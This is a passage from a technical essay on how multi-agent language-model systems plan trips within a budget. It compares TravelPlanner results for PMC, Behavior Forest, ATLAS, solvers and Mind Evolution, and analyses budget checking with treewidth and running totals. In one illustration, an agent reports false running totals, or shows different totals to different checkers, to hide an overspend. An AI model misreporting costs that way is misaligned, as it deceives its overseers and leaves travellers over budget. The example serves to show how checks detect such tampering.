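The budget needs coordination in both cases. The minimum stay is a problem only when the work is divided by day, as in one of the failed trips in *HiMAP-Travel*. The travellers had two nights in Charlotte. The planner for the third day booked one room, and the planner for the fourth booked another with a two-night minimum, although only one night remained. The trip was otherwise fine and cost $1,642 of a $1,900 budget. The shared record doesn't track minimum stays, so the booking went through. An agent responsible for all the hotels would have seen both nights.

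PMC, the system of Zhang, Goh and colleagues, divides the work by type of task. A manager agent splits the request into subtasks, such as finding a flight or a hotel, and records which ones depend on which. It passes each local constraint to the agent for the relevant subtask and marks the budget as a global constraint. Before each subtask starts, another agent fills in details from the earlier ones, such as the airport where the travellers arrive. When all the results are in, a final agent puts the trip together and applies the global constraints.

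In PMC, therefore, one agent sees every result and makes the budget decisions, but it depends on the other agents for its options. As Zhang, Goh and colleagues describe it, the process runs in one direction, so if the hotel agent returns only expensive rooms, the final agent can't request cheaper ones.

With GPT-4 in the two-stage mode, PMC passed 42.68% of 308 three-day test requests when it had a hint about TravelPlanner's unusual rules, and 22.40% without the hint. A single GPT-4 agent that searched and planned by itself passed 2.92% and 0.65%. The next table compares PMC with GPT-4 in the sole-planning mode, which gave the single model all the information in advance. Both had the hint, and the figures are percentages of plans that met each constraint:

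| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum stay, GPT-4 alone | 62.3 | 53.9 | 53.7 |
| Minimum stay, PMC | 95.9 | 93.3 | 89.0 |
| Budget, GPT-4 alone | 50.0 | 34.6 | 14.6 |
| Budget, PMC | 46.7 | 42.3 | 46.3 |

PMC did much better on the minimum stay, as expected when a single agent handles accommodation. Its advantage on the budget is larger than it looks, because invented or missing entries apparently count as budget failures, and PMC's plans had more of them because it had to search for everything. At most 70 to 76% of its plans were free of such entries, so it kept to the budget in at least 66% of those plans for easy requests, 56% for medium and 66% for hard. The corresponding figures for GPT-4 alone are about 55%, 39% and 18%.

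Dividing the work seems to have helped with a constraint that still applied to the whole plan. Zhang, Goh and colleagues argue that settling the local constraints first leaves the final agent with a simpler problem. The results fit this explanation, since PMC's advantage was greatest on the hard requests, which have the most local constraints. But better prompts could account for some of that advantage, because the researchers tuned PMC's prompts on the validation set.

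### Branches that share a budget

Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest*, also divide a trip by type of booking, but they connect the agents while they work. Four branches plan transport, accommodation, meals and attractions in parallel. In each branch, a behaviour tree (a control structure that decides which step comes next) calls on a language model to propose options that meet the local constraints. When one branch spends money, the system updates what the others can spend:

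ΔCost(plan_i, B_i) ⇒ Update(B_j)

Here plan_i is the plan from branch i, B_i is that branch's budget and B_j is the budget of another branch. If transport takes $400 of a $900 budget, the other three branches share the remaining $500. When a combination of plans breaks a global constraint, the system records that combination so that it won't come up again, then sends the affected branches back for new options, with up to three retries.

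With DeepSeek-V3, Behavior Forest passed 91.67% of the 180 validation requests in the two-stage mode and 94.44% in the sole-planning mode. In the two-stage mode, it met the budget in all 60 easy requests, 93.3% of medium ones and 88.3% of hard ones. Without coordination between branches, its final pass rate in that mode fell to 75.56%, which is 29 fewer requests.

Yuan and colleagues don't report the budget pass rate for this version, so we can't tell how many of those 29 trips went over budget. They describe the coordination as mainly about the budget, but it must have done more than control spending, because removing it also cut the share of plans that met every commonsense constraint from 94.44% to 76.67%.

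Three quarters of the trips passed even without coordination. Separate branches can stay within a budget if each tends to choose cheap options, or if the budget leaves enough slack. In another test, Yuan and colleagues removed the step that ranks each branch's options, so the system chose at random. The pass rate fell to 77.78%, almost as low as without coordination. Good choices within the branches seem to matter about as much as coordination between them.

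### One planner and a separate checker

ATLAS gives each agent a role rather than a part of the itinerary. One agent searches for options, and another lists every constraint it can find in the request, the search results and common sense. A planner then writes the whole itinerary, and a checker compares it with the list.

The checker can return three verdicts. If the plan is valid, planning ends. If it's invalid, the planner revises it using the checker's comments and the history of failed attempts. If the checker concludes that no valid plan exists among the options found so far, another agent works out what is missing and requests a new search. For example, if no private room in the chosen cities accepts young children, that agent may suggest a different city, much as the coordinator in HiMAP-Travel does.

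ATLAS treats the budget as one constraint on its list, and the agents don't have to divide it. Keeping to the budget depends on the checker noticing when the total is too high. *HiMAP-Travel* objects that this wastes effort, because the planner may write seven days of a trip before the checker detects overspending on the first. The complaint about speed is reasonable, but checking a complete plan has the advantage that every cost is known.

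With Gemini 2.5 Pro, ATLAS passed 44.4% of the validation requests and 35.0% of the test requests. HiMAP-Travel scored almost 18 points higher on the test requests because it did better on the commonsense constraints, with 67.0% against 40.5%, not because it handled budgets better. ATLAS met all the hard constraints, which include the budget, in 70.6% of test plans, against 66.1% for HiMAP-Travel. The model in HiMAP-Travel had trained on TravelPlanner requests and could have learned the commonsense rules from its rewards, as the trained version of GPT-4o seems to have done.

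This table puts the main TravelPlanner results for the four systems side by side:

| System | Model | Mode | Requests | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiMAP-Travel | Qwen3-8B, trained | two-stage | 1,000 test | 52.7% |
| ATLAS | Gemini 2.5 Pro | two-stage | 1,000 test | 35.0% |
| PMC, with hint | GPT-4 | two-stage | 308 test, three-day trips | 42.7% |
| PMC, without hint | GPT-4 | two-stage | 308 test, three-day trips | 22.4% |
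| PMC, run by Yuan and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 | two-stage | 180 validation | 30.0% |
| Behavior Forest | DeepSeek-V3 | two-stage | 180 validation | 91.7% |
| Behavior Forest | DeepSeek-V3 | sole-planning | 180 validation | 94.4% |

Few of these rows can be compared directly. *HiMAP-Travel* claims to beat a system whose figures are identical to PMC's by ten points, but those figures come only from three-day trips. The fairest comparison is between PMC and Behavior Forest with DeepSeek-V3, on the same requests and in the same mode. The gap there is more than 60 points, and sharing the budget explains only part of it, since Behavior Forest still passed 75.56% without any coordination.

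### What division itself contributes

To separate the gain from shorter contexts from the loss through hidden spending, a study would need to vary the division of work and the shared record independently. The results in *HiMAP-Travel* fill three of the four cells, all for Qwen3-8B on the validation requests:

| | No shared record | Shared record |
|---|---|---|
| One planner for the whole trip | 45.6% | not reported |
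| One planner per day | 43.2% | 52.8% |

Without the shared record, separate planners did no better than one sequential planner, even though they still had a coordinator and could bargain. The difference was about two points, well within the variation between the sequential planner's training runs. Repeated restaurants, overspending and other conflicts between days therefore cancelled out any benefit from shorter contexts.

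Adding the record put the separate planners about seven points ahead of the sequential planner, but it might have helped the sequential planner just as much. If a sequential planner with the same record also reached about 53%, dividing the work would have improved only speed. That would still be useful, since HiMAP-Travel planned a seven-day trip in 72 seconds, compared with 190 for the sequential planner. If the sequential planner stayed near 46% even with the record, much of the gain would be due to the separate contexts.

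*HiMAP-Travel* does list a version "without parallelism" at 45.6%, but this may not fill the gap. The score matches the sequential planner's to the nearest tenth of a point, so it may be the same result under another name. If it is instead the full system with its day planners run one after another, the drop is hard to explain, because planners with the same contexts and the same record shouldn't do worse when run in sequence.

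Yuan and colleagues also ran a sequential version of Behavior Forest. It took 428 seconds instead of 122, but they report no pass rate for it.

PMC offers better evidence that division can improve a plan, because its separate hotel agent did so well on the minimum-stay rule. That benefit may be smaller for newer models. All four systems use older or smaller models, and GPT-5.6, working alone, stayed within most of the budgets in TREK.

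## Is a broken limit easier to detect than to avoid?

A broken limit is easier to detect than to avoid if the plan lists every cost and the checker knows the limit, because checking the total then takes only addition. Staying within a budget is also easy by itself, but it becomes difficult when the plan must include everything else the traveller wants. Two systems that gave a language model an exact checker or a solver passed more than 90% of TravelPlanner's requests, using models that passed about 5% by themselves. But both systems also had access to the benchmark's rules, which an ordinary agent lacks. Language models have a much weaker record when they do the checking themselves.

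### Adding up a plan and finding one

Suppose a plan has n choices, such as rooms and meals, with m options for each. Checking its total means adding n prices and comparing the sum with the budget. If one choice doesn't affect the price of another, finding a plan within budget is hardly more work. The planner looks through all n × m prices and takes the cheapest option for each choice.

A minimum standard for each item doesn't make the problem much harder. If every restaurant needs at least four stars, the planner can remove those with fewer and take the cheapest of the rest. The problem becomes harder when the standard applies to the whole trip, so that a better hotel can make up for a worse dinner.

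Take the three-day trip with a $900 budget again, where three plain days cost $780 and leave $120 of slack. Suppose that the upgrades now differ:

| Upgrade | Extra cost | Extra quality points | Points per $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | $80 | 8 | 1.00 |
| Day 2 | $60 | 5 | 0.83 |
| Day 3 | $60 | 5 | 0.83 |

A planner that always buys the best-value upgrade starts with day 1. That leaves $40, which is too little for another upgrade, so it ends with 8 points. Upgrading days 2 and 3 instead costs exactly $120 and gives 10 points. If the traveller wants at least 10 points, the planner has to skip the best-value upgrade.

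This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which someone packs the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. It is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly as the problem grows. Trying every combination soon becomes impossible, since choosing among 30 restaurants for each of 21 meals gives 30²¹ combinations, or about 10³¹.

The worst case can make travel planning sound harder than it is, though. If prices are in whole dollars, a program can fill in a table of the best quality that it can reach for each amount of money:

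V_i(b) = the largest value of V_i−1(b − c) + q, over all options for choice i

Here V_i(b) is the best total quality from the first i choices with b dollars to spend, and each option has a cost c and a quality q. For the 21 meals and a budget of $1,900, this takes about 1.2 million steps (21 × 30 × 1,900), which a computer can do in seconds. Other rules complicate the table. For example, to avoid repeating a restaurant, the program must also track which ones it has used.

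### Showing that no plan fits

Showing a plan that fits the limit proves that one exists. Proving that none fits is sometimes just as simple. For example, if the budget for the three-day trip is $700 and the cheapest options for each day add up to $780, no plan can fit.

If a trip must also meet a quality requirement, checking the cheapest trip may not show whether any plan works, because that trip may fit the budget but fall short on quality. A proof that no plan works has to rule out every combination, either one by one or by an argument that covers many at once. Most computer scientists doubt that a short proof exists in every such case. A false claim that no plan works can therefore be harder to expose than a plan that goes over budget, unless someone finds a plan that works. GPT-5.6's success at refusing impossible trips in TREK may not extend to such cases.

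### Translating the request for a solver

Software for problems of this kind has existed for decades. *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, by Hao, Chen and colleagues, describes a system in which the language model translates the request into conditions and a solver chooses the hotels and flights. A solver is a program that either finds values that satisfy all the conditions or proves that none exist.

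The model first writes out the steps in English, then turns each one into Python code. For a five-day trip to two cities, one step concerns the dates of the three journeys. With the days numbered from 0 to 4, the conditions are:

t₁ = 0, t₃ = 4 and t₁ < t₂ < t₃

The travellers leave on the first day, return on the last and change cities on some day in between. Other code collects the flights, rooms and restaurants and adds conditions for them. The solver then searches for a complete trip.

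The system passed 93.9% of TravelPlanner's 1,000 test requests with Claude 3 Opus as the translator, 90.2% with GPT-4, and 67.8% with Mistral Large. By comparison, o1-preview passed 10.0% of the validation requests when it planned the trips directly with all the information in its prompt.

Most failures left the traveller with no plan rather than an invalid one. The version with Claude 3 Opus delivered a plan for 95.4% of the test requests, and about 98% of those plans were valid. Even the version with Mistral Large, which delivered a plan for only 69.9% of requests, produced valid plans in 97% of the cases where it delivered one. A traveller who relies on the system can notice a missing plan much more easily than an overspend.

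Hao and colleagues allowed the solver up to 30 minutes per request, and it ran out of time on only 1.3% of them. Most of the remaining failures probably came from translating requests for the solver. When GPT-4 first sorted each request into fixed fields, such as budget and room rule, its score on the test set rose from 90.2% to 97.0%. Part of that gain may have come from the field descriptions, which gave the model more information about what mattered.

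An ordinary agent has neither the solver nor the prompt that showed how to use it. That prompt contained three worked examples, each divided into nine parts, with human-written code for almost every step. The examples presumably covered rules that the user never states, such as the minimum stay, because a system that ignored those rules could hardly have passed so many requests.

The solver also helped with impossible requests. Hao and colleagues collected 39 requests for international trips that no plan could satisfy and made 12 TravelPlanner requests impossible. For each one, the solver identified a set of conflicting conditions, and the model advised a simulated traveller on how to change the request, for up to ten rounds. On average, this produced a workable trip for 78.6% of the international requests and 85.0% of the TravelPlanner ones. Without the solver, the rates were about 25%,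 but that version had to make all its suggestions at once, so the solver doesn't account for the whole difference. On the international requests, the success rate was lowest, at 59.0%, when the traveller refused to change the budget.

A solver can only enforce the conditions it receives. If the model leaves out the cost of the return flight, the solver may choose a trip that exceeds the budget once that flight is included. Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, tested how well models handle unusual requirements by adding one-sentence constraints to standard puzzles, such as a rule that whoever moves the red block must move the yellow one next. Performance fell by about half, both when models planned directly and when they wrote code for a solver. None of the published examples concerns a budget, and "at most $900" is easier to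 translate into code than a rule about the order of moves. Still, the high scores on TravelPlanner are partly due to its requirements coming from a short, familiar list.

### Searching with the scoring program

Another way to use an exact checker is to let the model write complete plans and then tell it what is wrong with them. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) does this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024. Its method, Mind Evolution, starts with several plans for the same trip. A program scores each plan and lists the constraints it breaks. The model then acts as a critic to analyse the faults and as an author to write a better plan, often by combining several earlier ones. Plans with higher scores are more likely to be used in the next round. The search stops when it finds a valid plan or has produced 800 plans.

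The scoring program is a modified version of TravelPlanner's own. Lee and colleagues compared four ways of using the model, with all the travel information in the prompt. These are the results on the 180 validation requests:

| Method | Requests passed | Average model calls |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5.6% | 1 |
| Up to 800 separate attempts | 55.6% | 472 |
| Ten plans, each revised for up to 80 turns | 82.8% | 280 |
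| Mind Evolution | 95.6% | 174 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger model, then solved the eight remaining requests with the same method. On the 1,000 test requests, the smaller model passed 95.2%, and the two models together passed all but one.

For 80 of the 180 requests, none of the 800 separate attempts produced a valid plan. If each attempt had an independent 5.6% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly have been valid. Differences in difficulty between requests explain some of this. Lee and colleagues suspect that the model also kept breaking rules it hadn't been given, such as the ban on repeating a restaurant. Separate attempts can't reveal such a rule to the model, because the program only accepts or rejects the finished plan. In Mind Evolution, the program reports which rule was broken, so the model can follow it next time.

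Another comparison supports this explanation. The method passed 76.1% of requests when the program returned only scores, and 91.1%, or 27 more requests, when it also returned written feedback. Changing how the search picks plans for a restart added the last few points. So part of the improvement came from learning what the benchmark required, rather than from getting better at fitting a trip into a budget. The paper gives no separate pass rate for the budget, so we can't tell how large each part was.

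The scoring program is the most important thing an ordinary agent lacks here. Lee and colleagues also wrote hints for the critic based on what went wrong in the validation set, and the agent had hundreds of attempts, which cost only about 29 cents per request. It would be easy to give any agent a program that adds up prices, but a program that contains every rule by which someone will judge the trip usually doesn't exist.

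A better planner also seems to make better use of a checker. Hao and colleagues cite results for LLM-Modulo, a framework in which outside critics check a model's plans. GPT-4-Turbo passed 4.4% of requests when it planned directly and 20% with LLM-Modulo, while o1-preview went from 10.0% to 65%. Lee and colleagues note that being able to check a plan doesn't by itself produce a valid one, so the planner still has to find a change that fixes one fault without causing another.

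### Certifying each choice before the next

The checks so far apply to finished plans. Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues (2026), in *State-Centric Decision Process*, check the work as the agent goes along. Before each action, the agent commits to a condition that should hold afterwards, such as "the outbound transport is chosen". It then acts, and a checker tests whether the condition holds. The agent moves on if it does and tries again otherwise. After several failures, the agent may revise the rest of the plan.

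On TravelPlanner, the conditions do include the budget. The agent's record of the trip holds a running total of the cost, which a program calculates the same way as the official scoring code. A three-day trip has 11 conditions, and a seven-day trip with three cities has 23. They start with the outbound transport and the rooms, then cover the daily meals and sights, and end with a check that the total is within budget.

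The program also filters the options before the model sees them. It removes anything that isn't in the database, breaks a stated requirement, clashes with earlier transport or repeats a restaurant or attraction. It also removes any option that fails this test:

running total + price of the option ≤ budget

The model then chooses from at most 30 options, listed cheapest first. In effect, a program enforces the budget before the model chooses.

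This test stops an overspend but doesn't reserve money for later. On the three-day trip, it would allow two pleasant days that leave too little money for a third, as would the shared record in HiMAP-Travel. In this version, the agent can retry a failed condition but can't undo an earlier choice, so it couldn't finish the plan. A stricter test that also counted the lowest possible cost of the remaining choices would reject the second pleasant day. Listing the cheapest options first probably helps the agent avoid such dead ends without the stricter test.

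The method worked well on the constraints it covered. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 93.8% of its plans for the 180 validation requests met all the hard constraints, compared with 55.6 to 61.7% for five other methods that Jeong and colleagues ran with the same model. The method's final pass rate was 61.7%, compared with 7.2 to 15.0% for the others. Jeong and colleagues also report that 20 to 30% of feasible trips went over budget when models wrote the plan in one go.

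GPT-4o gave similar results, with 93.9% of plans meeting the hard constraints and 65.6% passing overall. That leaves about 51 plans that met every hard constraint, including the budget, but broke a commonsense one. The paper states that its filters cover every constraint in the official scoring, yet the five it lists don't mention the minimum stay. The minimum stay is the most likely cause of these failures, because plans with missing or invented entries should have failed the hard constraints too, and the other filters deal with repetition and transport. The paper also reports that failures concentrate on the choice of hotel and the return transport. If this reading is right, the agent confirmed every condition on its list but still chose rooms the travellers couldn't book, because the list omitted the minimum stay.

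The certification's own contribution is hard to determine. Jeong and colleagues estimate that TravelPlanner scores would fall from 96.7 to 75.0 without it, on a different scale from the final pass rate. They calculated this by rescoring recorded runs under different rules, not by running the agent again. They also note that the filters already do part of the checker's job. The natural comparison would be an agent with the filters but no certification.

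### Language models as checkers

In all the TravelPlanner results above, the final check of a budget is a matter for ordinary code. A language model is a less reliable checker, at least on the older evidence. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Analysis of LLM Contributions to Planning*, asked models to judge finished plans for trips, university timetables and workouts. The table shows how often they were right, in percent:

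| Question | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V2.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this TravelPlanner trip valid? | 45.5 | 48.9 | – |
| Is this timetable feasible? (hardest level) | 51.5 | 54.3 | 55.5 |
| Does the timetable's total room use pass a threshold? (hardest level) | 3.1 | 1.0 | 97.4 |
| Does this workout meet every constraint? | 84.0 | 82.0 | – |

The trips were evenly split between valid and invalid plans, so random guessing would have been right half the time. Both models scored slightly below that, so they were no better than chance at checking complete trips. The paper, however, describes them as barely above the baseline.

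That doesn't mean the models couldn't add. A trip can also be invalid because it breaks the minimum stay or repeats a restaurant, and a checker that doesn't know those rules will approve it. Li and colleagues partly blame such unstated requirements for the models' mistakes. But the timetable rules are explicit. Two classes can't use the same room at once, and every class has to fit in its room. The models still did little better than chance on the hardest timetables.

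The question about total room use comes closest to testing an aggregate limit. Guessing on a yes-or-no question would score about 50%, not 3%, so GPT-4o and DeepSeek must have given the same wrong answer almost every time. Claude may have scored 97.4% by always giving the opposite answer. If so, none of the three was calculating the total. The models did much better on the workouts, which also have a limit on a sum, the total exercise time. But the paper doesn't report what share of the workouts were valid, so a model that approved nearly everything might have scored just as well.

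These models date from 2024 and didn't write out long reasoning as current ones do. Later reasoning models add well, so one given an itemised plan and the budget should have little trouble finding an overspend. It's less clear that newer models are equally good at noticing missing items or unstated rules.

Two studies from 2026 show that imperfect checks by a model can still be useful, though neither tests such a checker on budgets. In *Verify-Backtrack Loop*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026) had a model check whether each subgoal was ready and served the final goal, and they report gains of up to 22 percentage points on tasks that involve operating apps. Jeong and colleagues had a model check answers to questions that require facts from several articles. When the checker certified the final goal, the answer was correct 79% of the time on HotpotQA, where questions need two facts, and 60% on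 MuSiQue, where they need up to four. When the agent had to answer without full certification, it was right only 41% and 19% of the time. A user who trusted the certificate completely would still have accepted wrong answers about one time in five on HotpotQA and two in five on MuSiQue.

A model that checks its own work may also repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error, as an agent did on the Fort Lauderdale trip from LongRCA Bench. A second model with the same notes might have done no better. ATLAS gives its checker a separate list of constraints, which helps when the planner loses track of one, but neither the planner nor the checker can detect a constraint that is missing from the list.

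### Missing costs and unstated rules

A check that adds up the prices correctly can also miss a broken limit if the plan leaves out a cost. Suppose the three-day trip has one pleasant day at $340 and two plain days at $260 each, for a total of $860. The agent left out the $60 airport taxi, so the travellers will actually spend $920. The listed prices and the addition are correct, but the plan passes the check even though the trip breaks the $900 limit.

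Different mistakes in the list require different checks:

| Mistake | Example | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong price | the plan lists a $300 room at $200 | looking up each booking |
| Wrong quantity | meals for two people instead of three | recalculating from the number of travellers |
| Missing cost | no taxi from the airport | a list of everything the trip needs |
| Invented booking | a hotel that doesn't exist | rejecting entries with no match in the database |

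The first two checks are easy to automate if the prices are available. The last check, which TravelPlanner's scoring seems to include, matters more when an agent repeatedly tests plans against the checker, because hundreds of attempts make it more likely that the agent will submit a plan with an invented hotel.

Missing costs are harder to detect, because someone has to decide in advance what a complete trip includes. Someone also has to decide which rules to check. The scoring program that guided Mind Evolution could give the model feedback about repeated restaurants because TravelPlanner's builders had written that rule down. An ordinary traveller may think of the budget and the dog but not of the minimum stay until the hotel refuses the booking. A checker can quickly spot that failure in the listing if they know to look for it.

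## When do checks of the parts guarantee the whole?

Checks of the parts guarantee that a finished plan meets all its constraints if each constraint falls entirely within at least one part, and if checkers whose parts overlap see the same version of what they share. A budget doesn't fall within one part unless that part contains every cost, but keeping a running total can solve this. More can go wrong while agents are still making the plan, because each part may have acceptable options that don't work together.

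### Constraint graphs

A constraint satisfaction problem consists of variables, the values each variable can take, and constraints that rule out some combinations of values. A solution gives every variable a value without breaking any constraint. *An Approach for Systematic Decomposition of Complex LLM Tasks* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a scheduling example in which Alice has to meet Bob and Charlie separately. Alice and Charlie are free in the morning and the afternoon, but Bob is free only in the afternoon.

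In simplified form, this problem has two variables, the times of the two meetings, and each can be morning or afternoon. One constraint is that Bob's meeting must be in the afternoon, and the other is that Alice can't attend both meetings at once. The only solution is for Alice to meet Charlie in the morning. If an agent books Charlie for the afternoon, the time suits both him and Alice, but it leaves no time for Bob.

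The constraint graph of a problem has a point for each variable and a line between any two variables that appear in the same constraint. If a trip has rules only about neighbouring days, such as a maximum drive from one day's hotel to the next, the graph is a chain. The graph doesn't show what the constraints require, so a trip has the same graph whether its budget is strict or generous.

### Pieces that fit in pairs but not together

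Suppose that Anna, Ben and Carla are each arriving on Saturday or Sunday, with three rules:

| Rule | Acceptable combinations |
|---|---|
| Anna and Ben arrive on the same day | Sat–Sat, Sun–Sun |
| Ben and Carla arrive on different days | Sat–Sun, Sun–Sat |
| Carla and Anna arrive on the same day | Sat–Sat, Sun–Sun |

Any two of these rules can hold together. For example, the first two hold if Anna and Ben arrive on Saturday and Carla arrives on Sunday. But all three rules can't hold together, because the first and third put all three people on the same day, which breaks the second. Atserias and Kolaitis give the same example in abstract form in *Gamma Acyclicity, Annotated Relations, and Consistency Witness Functions* (2025).

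Two lists of acceptable combinations are consistent if every entry in each list agrees with some entry in the other on the variables the lists share. Here every pair of lists is consistent, so three checkers who compared their lists two at a time would find nothing wrong.

The problem arises because the rules form a loop. Without the third rule, they form a chain, and someone can choose Anna's day, then Ben's, then Carla's without getting stuck. Atserias and Kolaitis describe a general theorem by Beeri and colleagues. Consistency between every pair of nonempty lists guarantees a joint solution, whatever the lists contain, if and only if the groups of variables are acyclic.

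Groups of any size are acyclic if they can be put in an order where everything each new group shares with the earlier groups lies within a single one of them. In the order Anna–Ben, Ben–Carla, Carla–Anna, the second group meets this condition because it shares only Ben with the first. But the third group fails it, because it shares Anna with the first group and Carla with the second, and neither of those groups contains both people.

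When there is a loop, comparing lists in pairs is not enough to rule out a conflict, but a loop doesn't always cause one. If all three rules required people to arrive on the same day, everyone could come on Saturday.

Larger groups can remove the loop. A tree decomposition collects the variables into overlapping groups, known as bags, and connects the bags in a tree, which is a network without loops. It must meet two conditions:

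1. For each constraint, at least one bag contains all its variables.
2. The bags that contain any given variable form a connected piece of the tree.

Suppose each bag has a solution to its own constraints, and neighbouring bags agree on the variables they share. The second condition extends this agreement to all bags containing a given variable, so each variable has a single value throughout. The first condition ensures that each constraint was checked in at least one bag. The solutions therefore combine into one that satisfies every constraint.

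The width of a decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth of a graph is the smallest width of any of its decompositions. A tree has treewidth 1. The rules for Anna, Ben and Carla have treewidth 2, because one bag has to contain all three people. So treewidth plus one is the number of variables that somebody has to consider together, even when the problem is divided as well as possible.

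### Splitting a budget with running totals

Take a plan with n costs, c₁ to cₙ, and a budget B:

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ B

All n costs appear in one constraint, so the graph has a line between every pair of costs, as *LP formulations for mixed-integer polynomial optimization problems* (Bienstock and Muñoz, 2015) notes for the knapsack problem. The variables of a single constraint must share a bag (Jansen and Kratsch, 2015, *A structural approach to kernels for ILPs*). One bag therefore contains all n costs, and the treewidth is n − 1, which *New Limits of Treewidth-based tractability in Optimization* (2018) gives for any graph with a line between every pair. For a week's trip with 30 prices, the treewidth is 29.

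A running total changes this. Let sᵢ be the amount spent after i choices:

s₁ = c₁

sᵢ = sᵢ₋₁ + cᵢ, for i = 2, …, n

sₙ ≤ B

Each constraint now involves at most three quantities. The bags, arranged in a row, are {c₁, s₁}, {s₁, c₂, s₂}, {s₂, c₃, s₃} and so on. Each cost appears in one bag, and each total except the last appears in two neighbouring bags, so both conditions for a tree decomposition hold. The largest bags have three members, so the width is 2. The treewidth can't be lower, because the three quantities in each addition all have lines between them.

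Running totals reduce the treewidth from 29 to 2 for 30 prices, but they don't reduce it for the three-day trip, since three costs already have a treewidth of 2. The derivation also explains Bessière and Van Hentenryck's earlier result that a limit on a sum splits into smaller constraints only with new variables for the partial sums.

Treewidth describes how to divide a problem while solving it, and it can overstate how hard it is to check a finished plan. For example, a ban on repeating a restaurant over nine meals also links every meal to every other, so its treewidth is 8. But comparing the meals in pairs is enough to check the finished plan, because each comparison fully checks one small constraint. The budget has no such small constraints until someone introduces the totals.

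A good plan can be hard to find even when the treewidth is low. Jansen and Kratsch used running totals to prove that choosing numbers that add up to an exact target remains NP-hard at treewidth 2. Their general method takes time proportional to d^(w+1), where w is the treewidth and d is the number of values each variable can take. At treewidth 2, that is d³. With totals in whole dollars from $0 to $900, d is 901 and d³ is about 730 million. With totals in cents, d³ is about a million times larger.

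For a budget, this formula overstates the work, because any two of the three quantities determine the third, but the work still depends on the number of possible totals. Other problems can be hard at treewidth 2 for different reasons. *Treewidth and the complexity of box-constrained quadratic programs* (Del Pia and Khajavirad, 2026) studies problems in which variables can take any value between 0 and 1 and the goal may include products of two variables. It gives a fast method for graphs without loops, but proves that the problem is already NP-hard at treewidth 2.

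### Whether the checkers can trust the totals

With running totals, each checker relies on a number from outside its own part. If the second day's checker is told that the first day cost $260 when it really cost $340, it may approve a plan that is over budget. HiMAP-Travel handles this with a shared record that all the planners use. Another approach lets the checkers test the totals themselves.

*Introduction to local certification* (Feuilloley, 2019) reviews research on networks in which each computer has information only about itself and its direct neighbours. For example, a computer in the middle of a long line can't determine whether the network is a line or a ring, because it has two neighbours, just like every computer in a ring.

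Each computer now gets a number that is supposed to be its distance from one end of the line. A computer numbered 0 checks that it has only one neighbour. Every other computer checks that one neighbour's number is lower by one and that the other neighbour's, if there is one, is higher by one. In a line, the correct numbers pass. In a ring, no set of numbers can pass, because the computer with the lowest number either is numbered 0 and has two neighbours, or has no neighbour with a lower number. A ring therefore fails the check even if the numbers come from someone trying to deceive the computers.

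Running totals work the same way. Two pleasant days and a plain one cost $940. Suppose an agent tries to hide this by reporting totals of $340, $640 and $900. The second checker adds the $340 for its day to the $340 already spent, gets $680 instead of $640, and rejects the plan. The agent could put the wrong addition on another day, but it can't avoid one, because if every addition is correct, the last total is the true sum.

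The total can therefore be trusted even without a trusted source, as long as every day has a checker and neighbouring checkers see the same number. If the agent can show $680 to the second checker and $640 to the third, all three will approve the trip. The checkers also need the right cost for their own day. If a hotel price is misread, as on the Fort Lauderdale trip in LongRCA Bench, every addition will be correct but the final total will be wrong.

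Feuilloley contrasts these labels with "advice", which the computers trust without checking. A running total that each checker accepts without verifying is advice in this sense.

### Shares, totals and prices

On the $900 trip, a plain day costs $260 and a pleasant one $340. Three plain days cost $780, which leaves $120, enough for one $80 upgrade. If an upgrade adds 10 points of quality on the first day, 8 on the second and 6 on the third, the best trip within budget upgrades only the first day and costs $860.

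The simplest way to divide the budget is to give each day an equal share of $300. This keeps the trip within budget without anyone needing to know what the others spend. But like the $300 ceiling considered earlier, it rules out every pleasant day, so the trip costs $780 and leaves $120 unused. Shares of $340, $280 and $280 would also stay within the budget and would allow the best trip, but whoever sets them has to know in advance which day benefits most from the extra money.

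Equal shares can also make a possible trip look impossible. If the cheapest options for the three days cost $380, $200 and $200, the trip costs $780 and fits the $900 budget, but the first day exceeds its $300 share.

A running total lets one day use money that another doesn't need. By itself, though, it can allow two pleasant days and leave too little for a third. A forecast prevents this dead end. Before each choice, the planner checks that:

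money spent, including this choice + $260 × days left ≤ $900

A pleasant first day passes, since $340 plus $520 for two plain days is $860. A pleasant second day would then fail, since $680 for two pleasant days plus $260 for a plain one is $940, so the planner chooses a plain second day. The third day also has to be plain, and the trip costs $860.

The theorem about consistent lists explains why the forecast works. Without the forecast, the second day's list of acceptable totals includes $680, but the third day has no acceptable option starting from $680. The forecast removes $680 from the list. The totals form a chain, so once neighbouring lists are consistent, every remaining choice leads to a complete trip.

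This guarantee depends on an accurate forecast. If the planner assumes that a plain day costs $200, it will accept two pleasant days and get stuck. If it assumes $330, it will reject even a plain first day, since $260 + $660 = $920, and wrongly conclude that the trip is impossible. Constraints that link the days make forecasting harder. For example, if the trip can't repeat a restaurant but the cheapest remaining days all use the same one, a forecast that adds up their prices will be too low.

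Even with a perfect forecast, the planner upgrades the first day that would benefit. If the upgrades were worth 6, 8 and 10 points instead, it would still upgrade the first day and get 6 points, although upgrading the third would give 10.

A price on each dollar, measured in points of quality, can direct the money to the right day even when each day is planned separately. If the price is λ, a day gets the $80 upgrade only if the upgrade adds more than λ × 80 points. At a price of 0.11, it must add more than 8.8 points. If the upgrades are worth 10, 8 and 6 points on the three days, only the first day gets one. If the values are in the opposite order, only the third day does.

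The price has to be right, however. At 0.09, the charge is 7.2 points, so two days get the upgrade and the trip costs $940. At 0.13, the charge is 10.4 points, so no day gets the upgrade and $120 goes unused. A coordinator can start with a low price and raise it until the trip fits the budget, but they have to check the total cost after each change, even though each day's choice is made separately.

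If the resulting trip fits, the price also limits how much better another trip could be:

best possible quality ≤ quality of this trip + λ × unspent money

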